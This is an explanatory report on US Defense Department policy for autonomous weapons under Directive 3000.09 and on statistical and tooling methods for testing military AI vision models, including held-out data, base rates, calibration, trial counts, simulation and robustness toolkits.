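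A directive binds DoD's own personnel. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012, and Hicks approved a revision in January 2023. The 2023 text reprints all five ethical principles and requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them and with the Pathway. For the most autonomous weapons, senior officials must check that consistency before a project can proceed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the White House ordered another update in June 2026, to be completed within 90 days.

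The directive would not apply to the vehicle detector on the Army's unarmed drone, but it would if the Army used the same software to find targets from an armed drone. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person monitors and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank them for the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself to the selected target.

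The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these categories depend on who selects the target, not on how advanced the technology is. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous. Anduril's much newer Altius drone can recognise and track targets, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses both examples to argue that policy, as well as engineering, determines how autonomous a weapon is in practice.

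The directive requires all of these categories to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo testing, but it bans none of them.

### What the directive asks of testers

DoD dropped "robustness" from the "reliable" principle in 2020, but the directive uses the word again. It requires weapons to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what the weapon does, so testing against a fixed set of decoys would not be enough. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, false signals, faulty interaction between people and machines, and situations nobody anticipated. Its testing rules apply however DoD buys the weapon, so even a fast-track purchase needs operational testing.

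A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or request the operator's input. Testers can measure this by delaying the target, moving it out of the area or cutting the radio link, and recording what the weapon does. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system's algorithms using new data.

But the directive, like the toolkit, contains no pass mark. AI has to be robust "according to design requirements", so a weak design requirement produces an easy test. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk, sensibly, because a weapon that never fires would meet that standard. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds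 for risk and reliability.

Testing continues after the first operational test. When engineers change a system, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where they can. They also look for new "operating states". A drone might have separate states for searching, tracking, attacking and returning, and a table called the "state transition matrix" records which state can follow which. If an update lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking, it adds a new transition between existing states, and DOT&E decides whether such a change requires a new operational test of the whole weapon. A change in surroundings can also call for more testing even if the software has not changed, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for this.

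### The senior review

Three senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins when a project moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
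| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the interface, training and tactics make it possible |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| AI Ethical Principles | Plans exist for consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
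| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first review mostly examines plans, and the second should examine evidence. Neither covers laboratory research or field experiments, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, explained when DoD released the revision, according to Breaking Defense. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear when a model that engineers retrain every few weeks would need new reviews.

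Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

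The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. A weapon defending a base no longer has to be located there, so its supervisor may be monitoring it remotely over a network. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said this change makes such weapons easier to develop. The revision also added an exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. Breaking Defense pointed out that a tank counts as equipment but usually has people inside.

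The deputy secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgency. The duties to test the weapon and to allow for human judgment still apply after a waiver, but officials outside the programme no longer check that anyone has carried them out. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires DoD to notify Congress of any waiver.

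### When the tanks scatter

Most semi-autonomous weapons skip the review, so the definition of "specific target group" helps determine which weapons are reviewed. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and expressly excludes a general class of targets, even a particular model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it is sent to destroy one formation, but autonomous if it is sent to destroy any tank of that model it can find.

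Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. Aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

The brigade's commander selected those tanks, and they are still the same tanks after they scatter. On this reading the weapon is still semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But the drones have to recognise the tanks, and unless they have tracked each one continuously, they will probably look for anything that resembles a tank of the right type in roughly the right place. The definition excludes that kind of target. A tank from another unit, or one whose crew is trying to surrender, may match the description as well as the original tanks do.

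The directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles supports the stricter reading. They count as semi-autonomous if the tactics used maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the operator chose. A missile that flies for twenty seconds can plausibly meet this condition, but drones that set off twenty minutes after the sighting are much less likely to.

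Engineers could keep the swarm in the semi-autonomous category by making the commander's selection expire after a set time, or once the tanks have spread beyond a set distance. The drones would then have to request a new decision, and turn back if jamming prevented them from getting one. Testers could check this on a range by having an operator select ten vehicles in formation, then scattering them, adding four more of the same model and cutting the radio link. If the drones attack any of the four added vehicles, the software is choosing targets that no operator selected. The manufacturer could still call this a malfunction and not an autonomous mode, because the definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do.

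The military service that wants the swarm initially decides whether to submit it for review. Under the directive, DoD's purchasing rules should require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. The service can ask a working group of officials from across DoD for advice, but it doesn't have to. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch called on DoD to specify which person or agency determines whether a weapon needs a review.

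## How a test of military AI is designed

The imagined vehicle detector failed its test because it found 340 of 400 vehicles in fog and needed to find 360. The value of that result depends on how the Army chose the vehicles, the foggy days and the measure of success. A detector that doesn't work can pass a badly designed test, and no one could tell from the score alone.

CDAO (2024) introduced four frameworks for planning such tests, covering the AI model, its integration with other equipment, the people who use it, and operational missions. According to CDAO's February 2024 slide briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, its guidance should get testers without AI expertise about 80 to 90% of the way to a solution.

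### From the mission to the trials

Testers start with the mission because it determines what counts as success. For the Army's detector, the mission is to warn a patrol in time. Testers then list the conditions that could change the result, such as weather, light, terrain, altitude and type of vehicle, and choose their measures. The first question for a team in CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* is whether its measures suit both the task and the operational setting.

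Testers usually start with the model alone, feeding it recorded video for which they know the right answers. They can easily repeat this thousands of times. They then test the complete system, with the real camera, processor and radio. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, also requires them to consider whether engineers compressed or converted the model to fit a particular platform, since either change may alter its answers. Finally, representative users carry out missions with the system against a realistic opponent.

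A patrol can hear about far fewer vehicles than the model detects. Suppose the model detects 95% of vehicles, 90% of the resulting alerts reach the analyst in time, and the analyst, who has grown used to false alarms, passes on 80% of the correct ones. If these losses are independent, the patrol hears about 68% of the vehicles (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80).

Government testers cannot always examine the model on its own, because the supplier may deliver a sealed product. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) observes that many test methods from research are poorly suited to military purchasing, because the developers and the government's testers work for separate organisations. When testers cannot examine the model on its own, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing the whole system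 for failures typical of machine learning, such as large reactions to small changes in the input.

In practice, testing also moves less neatly from model to mission, because trials with users may show that the team measured the wrong thing. CDAO warned testers from experience that their first choice of measures would be wrong. It also said their first split of the data into training and test sets would almost certainly be wrong, so they should save some data.

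### Data the developers never see

Project Maven caught a bad update because it had withheld its test data from the vendor. In December 2024 the Department of Defense made withholding such data from developers a rule for operational testing. Its manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters and validation data to compare versions and adjust the training. They share the third, test data, with the government so that both sides can score the finished model in the same way. The fourth, independent test data, shares no examples with the others, and the developers never receive it.

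The independent collection should include both familiar and new kinds of examples, so that testers can see how the model performs when conditions change. It should also grow over time. The manual focuses on models trained with labelled examples and does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Secrecy matters because developers can fit a model to a test without meaning to cheat. If they see that version 12 scored badly on white lorries, they will add white lorries to the training data. Version 13 will then score better on that test than it would on fresh video, because the test set has guided the training. Testers can avoid this by running the model themselves, or by sending the developers unlabelled images and scoring their answers. They can also ask the developers to predict the score beforehand. A result far below the prediction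 suggests that the model has memorised peculiarities of its training data, which engineers call overfitting.

Splitting the data at random may still make the test too easy. If a drone filmed one village for an hour and the team puts every tenth frame in the test set, the training set will contain nearly identical frames. Holding out the whole village, or every flight from one month, gives a better idea of how the model will perform somewhere new.

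### What to count

A detector that looks for one kind of target can produce four outcomes. An alert is a true positive if the object is a target and a false positive if it is not. When the detector gives no alert, the result is a false negative if the object is a target and a true negative if it is not. Testers count all four outcomes and calculate several measures from them.

| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
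|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results ÷ all results | How often the detector is right overall |
| Recall | True positives ÷ all targets | How many of the targets it finds |
| Precision | True positives ÷ all alerts | How many of its alerts are right |
| False-alarm rate | False positives ÷ all non-targets | How often it mistakes something else for a target |

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision, meaning that most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose a unit is looking for missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. The invented detector below works well in clear weather and less well in fog. The counts are averages over many such searches.

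| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| Launchers found, out of 50 | 47.5 | 40 |
| False alerts, from 9,950 other vehicles | 199 | 497.5 |
| Precision | 19% | 7% |

Even in clear weather, about four alerts in five are false, because only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, a share known as the base rate. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. Fog raises the number of missed launchers from 2.5 to 10 and adds about 300 false alerts, which the analyst has to check in worse visibility.

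A test set with the wrong mix of vehicles would hide this. If half the vehicles in the test were launchers, the same detector would have a precision of about 98% in clear weather. Testers often collect many examples of the target because 50 launchers are too few to measure recall well. They can still estimate precision in the field by measuring recall and the false-alarm rate separately and applying a realistic base rate, as in the table. Both rates may change with the surroundings, so this works only if the test included the kinds of ordinary vehicle that the unit will meet.

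Accuracy is even more misleading here, because the detector is 98% accurate in clear weather but a program that never gave an alert would be 99.5% accurate. The Department of Defense guidebook makes the same point with a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

Testers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, to show the effect of moving the alert threshold. Neither measure depends on the base rate, so if two units have the same curve but different base rates, the share of alerts that are correct (precision) could differ greatly between them. A plot of precision against recall would show this difference.

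Some teams combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses four times as many targets. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to check that developers trained the system to reflect how soldiers weigh missed targets against false alarms.

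For models that estimate a quantity, a low average error can hide rare but serious errors. For example, one model that estimates the distance to a vehicle might always be 10 metres off, while another is 1 metre off in 99 cases out of 100 and 500 metres off in the remaining case. The second has the smaller average error, about 6 metres, but would be much more dangerous for aiming a weapon. Squaring the errors before averaging them reverses the ranking. Machine-learning models produce extreme errors more often than standard statistical methods assume, according to the guidebook, so testers may need to study the worst cases individually.

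Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the alerts scored at 0.9 are correct. Testers check calibration by grouping alerts by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its alerts that were correct. If only 70 out of 100 alerts scored at 0.9 are correct, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An analyst who trusted those scores would check too few alerts.

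The base rate affects calibration too. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one that the vehicle is a launcher. If the unit uses the model where there is one launcher for every 199 other vehicles, and the images are otherwise similar, the odds fall to nine to 199. The model still gives a score of 0.9, but the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is about 4%.

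### How many trials a claim needs

A small test can give a good score by luck. The detector that found 85% of 400 vehicles in fog probably has a true recall between about 81% and 88%, so it is unlikely to have missed the 90% pass mark by chance. But a detector with a true recall of 88% would pass about one such test in eight. If a supplier submitted five such detectors, each tested on fresh video, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one passed.

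Rare failures need many more trials. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean run became implausible. Setting the chance at 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim a failure rate below 1%, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Claiming a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and claiming one below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

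A single failure makes the test longer. Supporting the 1% claim takes 473 trials in total after one failure and 628 after two. Testers have to decide on the number of trials beforehand, because a team that keeps adding trials until the figures look good will eventually get the result it wants by luck.

The rule can also reject systems that meet the requirement. A system that fails once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that the 1% requirement allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to fail less than once in about 2,800 trials. A programme office can reduce this risk by paying for a longer test that allows a few failures. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and had just adopted a strategy that prioritises speed, so programme offices must weigh longer tests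 against pressure to deliver quickly.

### When 300 trials are not 300 trials

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. A video camera running at 30 frames per second takes 300 pictures of the same lorry in ten seconds. If the model recognises the lorry in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the next 299, so the test shows little more than that the model can recognise one lorry from one angle.

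Suppose instead that the 300 images come from ten flights, with 30 images from each. If all the images from a flight succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. If the results within a flight are less closely linked, the bound falls between 26% and the figure for 300 independent images. Statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of images, *m* is the number of images in each flight and *r* is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0.5 leaves about 19 effective trials and an upper bound of about 14%.

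A test without failures cannot reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. Testers have to estimate it from earlier tests or treat each flight as one trial. Repeating the same image does not help with most current models, because they produce the same output each time.

Independent trials can also mislead if they are run in the wrong conditions. A system might fail once in 1,000 trials in clear air and three times in ten in fog. In a region where a fifth of missions take place in fog, its overall failure rate would be about 6%. If the Army runs all 300 trials in clear air, the system has a 74% chance of passing every one, and the testers would then claim a failure rate below 1%. That claim would be correct for clear air, but the rate across the region would be at least six times higher than claimed, and running more trials in clear air would not correct the error.

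### Covering the conditions

Testing each condition separately solves this problem when there are few conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors with four settings each, such as weather, light, terrain, altitude and vehicle, produce 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 trials.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of trials by covering every combination of settings for a few factors at a time, instead of for all five. Each trial sets all five factors, so it includes ten pairs of settings, such as fog with dusk and dusk with forest. There are 160 possible pairs, and a carefully chosen list of 16 trials includes each of them once. Covering every group of three settings takes 64 trials.

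The saving depends on failures having simple causes. The list of 16 will expose a detector that fails whenever there is fog at dusk. If the detector fails in fog at dusk only over snow, the list has a one-in-four chance of including that combination. Learned models also tend to fail only some of the time in a given condition, so testers need to repeat the trial for each item on the list.

The same idea can reveal gaps in existing data. A test set may contain many pictures of snow and many taken at dusk, but none of snow at dusk. The Department of Defense manual suggests comparing the combinations in a data set with those in the operational environment as one way to judge whether a test is adequate. Another way is to measure how much the test data differ from the training data. Neither method can account for a factor that nobody thought to record, such as dirt on the lens.

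Testers also use similar lists in designed experiments to estimate how much each factor matters. In the list of 16, each kind of weather appears four times, once with each kind of light and once with each kind of terrain. Testers can therefore compare the average results for fog and clear air without light or terrain distorting the comparison. Such a short list can't separate every effect, so a failure that occurs only in fog at dusk may look like an effect of terrain, and testers add combinations to tell the two apart.

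Range staff cannot schedule fog, so they tend to run many trials on the one foggy morning they get. Those trials all share the same fog, so the team needs several foggy mornings to learn about fog in general.

Some researchers use early results to choose later trials. They model how a scenario's settings affect performance, then concentrate on the ranges of settings that matter most. This suits learned models, whose weak spots may lie anywhere, but the Department of Defense guidebook describes it as relatively complex to do. Testers would also need a separate, representative sample to estimate the overall failure rate, because a search for failures will produce them more often than soldiers would encounter them.

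### Measuring how quickly performance falls

Fog can reduce visibility to three kilometres or to 300 metres, but a list of conditions records only whether fog is present. To measure the effect of severity, testers can draw a robustness curve, which plots performance against the size of a change. Suppose detector A finds 98% of vehicles in clean images and detector B finds 95%. As the testers add blur, A drops below 90% at the second of ten levels, while B stays above 90% until the sixth. B is probably the better choice for a battlefield, even though A scores higher on an ordinary test.

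Such curves can represent two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, individual inputs change slightly, as when a camera adds noise or tilts. The size of the change is easy to state, for example as an angle. Testers can apply random changes to estimate typical performance, or search for the change that does the most damage, though they may not find it. The search is useful even if no enemy is likely to interfere with the system, because it exposes weaknesses that random changes may miss.

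The second kind is distribution shift, such as when the Army buys a new sensor or the enemy fields a new vehicle. Testers need new data for this and a way to measure how much it differs from the old data. One statistical measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each observation is under the old and new conditions, but specialists may need to design a measure for a particular sensor. Testers may also lower the passing score as the difference grows, provided that they set it before the test.

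Altering stored images is cheaper than changing the scene in front of the camera, but the test results are less convincing. Software can darken a photograph evenly, while at real dusk shadows also lengthen and drivers turn on their headlights. Results on altered images therefore need some confirmation from images taken in real conditions.

### What simulation can cover

Simulation lets testers run scenarios that would be too dangerous, expensive or numerous for a test range, such as a hundred drones flying through missile fire. They can also rerun a scenario with only one factor changed to see its effect. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the Defense Science Board, another committee of outside advisers, recommended using simulation to explore thousands of cases and then checking selected difficult ones in real-world tests.

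The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software on its intended processors, in real time, with artificial sensor data. To build one, the government needs the rights to the software and people who can keep the simulation working as the developers update the software. The simulation's timing must also match the real system's. If simulated images reach the model a fraction of a second earlier than real ones would, a drone that avoids an obstacle in the simulation may still hit it on the test range.

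DoD requires its components to verify, validate and accredit simulations. Verification checks that the programmers built what they intended. Validation compares the simulation with reality, and accreditation is an official's decision that the simulation is good enough for a particular use. A simulator accredited for training pilots may be useless for testing a vision model, because it can leave out details that people ignore but the model relies on.

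Suppose testers film 100 real scenes and recreate each one in a simulator. The detector misses the vehicle in ten real scenes and ten simulated ones, so its recall is 90% in both. These averages don't show whether it missed the same scenes. If it did, the simulator reproduces something that makes a scene difficult. If it missed only one scene in both versions, the overlap is no better than chance, and the simulator is of little use for finding the conditions in which the detector fails.

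Testers can also compare the real and synthetic images before they run the detector. The guidebook suggests principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a large data set. If the patterns differ greatly, the simulator probably has a flaw. Similar patterns are weaker evidence that the simulator is sound, because the detector may rely on a small detail that the analysis leaves out. This risk is greater if the developers trained the detector on images from the same simulator, because it may have learned to recognise how the simulator draws tanks.

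Simulations are least well validated for the conditions testers most want to simulate. Testers may have real data from clear weather and light jamming but none from heavy jamming combined with a missile attack. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that existing methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Many simulated successes under such conditions mostly show that the system works in the simulator.

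The guidebook proposes building several simulations of increasing fidelity and running live tests alongside them. Testers could run a million cases in a simple simulation, repeat the suspicious ones in a detailed simulation and test a few dozen live on the range. But as of February 2025, the armed services had published no procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models, and DoD had issued no official guidance on how to meet its own rules for validating the data behind those models.

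### Proof instead of sampling

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property in every case within a defined set. For a small image model, engineers might prove that changing any of a given photograph's pixels by up to two brightness levels cannot alter the model's answer. Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, and the 3/*n* rule does not apply because the proof does not rely on sampling.

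Formal methods can prove how a model behaves across a set of inputs, but the set is hard to define. "Every image of a tank in fog" has no exact mathematical meaning, unlike "every image within two brightness levels of this one". A proof about small brightness changes does not cover a tank photographed from a new angle, and the calculations become much harder as models grow. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore treats formal methods as a complement to physical testing. DARPA has funded work on broader guarantees through AI Quantified, a programme announced in 2024 that aims to establish mathematically when a model will have a given capability. Any such guarantee will rest on assumptions about the inputs, which testers will still have to check in the field.

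## Testing against weather, worn sensors and jamming

Testers can check a vision model on stored images long before a foggy morning comes along, and CDAO pays for shared software that helps them do it. Its programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), grew out of a practical problem. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, DoD programmes had been developing their own test tools with little guarantee that these would work together. (Kitware, a New York software company, makes two of the JATIC tools.)

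CDAO limited JATIC to testing models, leaving out the radios, aircraft and operators around them, because the same model-testing tools can serve many missions. JATIC began with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. In 2026 CDAO still listed the programme among its testing resources.

### The JATIC tools

One supplier's detector may return its answers in a format that another company's scoring program cannot read. MAITE, short for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering, avoids most of the work of converting between formats by defining a common interface for five kinds of component: the dataset, the data loader that delivers images in batches, the augmentation that alters them, the model, and the metric that compares the model's answers with the labels. The Army could then run three suppliers' vehicle detectors on the same images and score them the same way. MAITE ensures only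 that the components fit together, not that the dataset includes conditions such as fog.

DataEval examines the images themselves. One of its measures, balance, looks for links between what an image shows and the circumstances in which somebody took it. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* gives the formula, which statisticians call mutual information:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) = Σ *P*(*y*, *m*) log [*P*(*y*, *m*) / (*P*(*y*) *P*(*m*))]

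Here *Y* is the label, *M* is a recorded circumstance such as the season, and the sum covers every combination of their values. When both are categorical, DataEval divides the result by the smaller of their entropies, which measure how varied each one is. The score then ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (one determines the other).

In a collection of 500 tanks and 500 lorries, 80% of the tanks might appear in summer and 80% of the lorries in winter. A model that ignored the vehicles and went by the season would then be right 80% of the time, even though the score of 0.28 looks low.

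DataEval also measures coverage. It converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together, and looks for images with few neighbours. A set of 100,000 images from a single afternoon may cover the operating conditions much worse than 5,000 from different seasons, places and sensors. But groups of vehicle images taken in urban, suburban and rural daylight can each look well covered even when the dataset has no images of night or bad weather. A separate measure, completeness, can detect this gap, because images with similar lighting and weather use only a fraction of the variation that the numbers can express. All these measures depend on how well the conversion works for the images in question, and balance also depends on someone having recorded the season.

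XAITK produces saliency maps, coloured overlays showing which parts of an image most affect a model's answer. The software hides random patches of the image, runs the model again and records whether it still detects the object. After many repetitions, each pixel has a score between −1 and 1. A high score means hiding the pixel tends to stop the model detecting the object, and a negative score means the pixel was making detection less likely. If the map for a tank is brightest over its shadow, the model will probably do worse under cloud.

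This method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a sealed product. But OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* recommends using it on a few interesting images, because a reasonable map may take 1,000 or more runs of the model and a person still has to interpret it.

JATIC's remaining tool for robustness, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), makes degraded copies of images. Another library, HEART, handles deliberate attacks. OpenTeams, a software company, documents a program called checkmaite that runs these tools together. In a test of the Army's vehicle detector, testers might first use DataEval and find that nearly all the images come from clear days. NRTK would then produce hazy copies, and MAITE's interface would let testers run the same detector and metric on each set. They could use XAITK to examine vehicles that the detector found in the clear originals but missed in the copies. A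 database described in OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* stores the results, so the team can compare them with the next version's.

### An NRTK test, step by step

NRTK reached version 1.0 in April 2026. Kitware developed it with CDAO funding, building on earlier research for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A test of the vehicle detector on a shaking drone could go like this:

1. The testers take labelled images from a steady camera in clear air and run the detector on them. It finds 96% of the vehicles, which becomes the baseline.
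2. They describe the camera and the view. A pixel covers a width on the ground equal to distance × pixel pitch ÷ focal length, where the pitch is the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. With a pitch of 5 micrometres, a focal length of 50 millimetres and a distance of one kilometre, each pixel covers 10 centimetres.
3. They choose levels of vibration. NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* offers light, medium and heavy settings of 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.001 radians. At one kilometre these correspond to a typical displacement of 30 centimetres, 50 centimetres and one metre, or 3, 5 and 10 pixels.
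4. NRTK produces a degraded copy of every image at each level. Depending on the test, it can alter the light before it reaches the sensor, as turbulent air does, add the sensor's own blur and noise, or imitate the compression that follows.
5. The testers run the unchanged detector on each set of copies, keeping the alert threshold where it was. The labels still apply, because the vehicles have not moved. (Lens distortion would shift them, and the labels would have to shift too.)
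6. They plot recall against vibration. In this invented case it falls to 95%, 92% and 61%.

Testers call the last drop a performance cliff. The detector works with half a metre of shake but not with a metre, so the team should test levels in between to find where it fails. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* also advises investigating curves that rise before they fall, since the model may be overfitted to one set of conditions. Teams should decide beforehand how large a drop matters. A loss of two percentage points may be acceptable in software that counts vehicles, but not in software that identifies threats.

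Each degradation added to a test multiplies the number of detector runs. OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* varies only blur, at five levels, but points out that three settings with five values each would require 125 passes through the dataset. For 10,000 images, that means 1.25 million runs. The program keeps the scores but discards the altered images, so testers who want saliency maps of the failures have to regenerate them.

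### Physics and generic corruption

Ordinary image-editing libraries can blur a photograph too. The tutorial's blur averages the pixels in small squares, and testers enlarge the squares to make the blur more severe. This is quick, but testers can't tell what flight conditions a five-pixel blur represents. With the camera above, it smears the scene by 50 centimetres at one kilometre and by 15 centimetres at 300 metres. A physics-based test calculates the blur from the vibration, the lens and the distance, so testers can compare the result with the drone's specifications or simulate a camera that the Army has not bought yet.

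Academic researchers mostly took the generic route. In 2018 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich developed what became the standard benchmark, applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to a large collection of everyday photographs at five levels of severity. They compared each model's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For corruption *c* and severity *s*, with *E* as the error rate,

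CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(model, *c*, *s*) / Σ *E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. If a model's error rates at the five levels of fog add up to 200 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 400, the model's CE for fog is 50%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

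The mCE was useful for comparing research models, but it is a poor basis for accepting a military one. It gives fog the same weight as each of the other 14 corruptions, so a model can make up for bad results in fog with good ones in noise. The photographs were also not military. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) introduced what its developers called the first such benchmark for overhead images, covering weather and deteriorating sensors. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already modelled the sensor itself by passing a large set of overhead images through a simulated camera. It distinguished this from an earlier study that had simply added noise, blurred the images and lowered the contrast.

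NRTK simulates some effects more rigorously than others. Its turbulence simulation uses the sensor's height, the distance to the target and a measure of how turbulent the air is. Its haze simulation is much simpler and, according to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, "does not attempt full atmospheric physics". It reduces contrast and blends in the colour of the sky, using a map of the distance to each part of the scene.

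Fog hides far objects more than near ones. In the simplest textbook model, an object keeps a share of its contrast equal to *e*^(−*βd*), where *d* is its distance and *β* is the density of the fog. If a vehicle at 500 metres keeps 37% of its contrast, one at a kilometre keeps about 14%. But NRTK's default setting assumes everything is equally far away. That is nearly true for a camera looking straight down, but for one looking along a road it makes distant vehicles too easy to see, unless testers supply a distance map.

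### One model, two scores

Suppose a detector is right 92% of the time in clear air, 80% in haze and 45% in smoke. Its overall accuracy is the average of these figures, weighted by how often each condition occurs. In a test with 70% clear images, 20% hazy and 10% smoky, it scores 85%. A unit that fights in clear air 20% of the time, haze 30% and smoke 50% will get 65% accuracy from the same model.

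| | Clear air | Haze | Smoke | Score in 70/20/10 mix | Score in 20/30/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 92% | 80% | 45% | 85% | 65% |
| Detector B | 88% | 82% | 60% | 84% | 72% |

The mix of test conditions can also change which model looks better. Detector A scores slightly higher than its rival in the first comparison and seven points lower in the second. Its supplier could win a contract without cheating if the test set happened to contain little smoke. An overall accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which conditions produced it.

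Reporting the three figures separately solves most of this problem, because each unit can apply its own weights. It does not help with untested conditions, and it assumes that "smoke" in the test was about as thick as smoke in the field.

### What happened to real models

The best-known public failure followed a change in sensor data, not bad weather. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its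 own confidence was 90%.

That is a calibration error of 65 percentage points, large enough for the confidence score to mislead an operator. Simpson was describing a change of input during a test, though Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from his account which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson attributed the drop to the training data.

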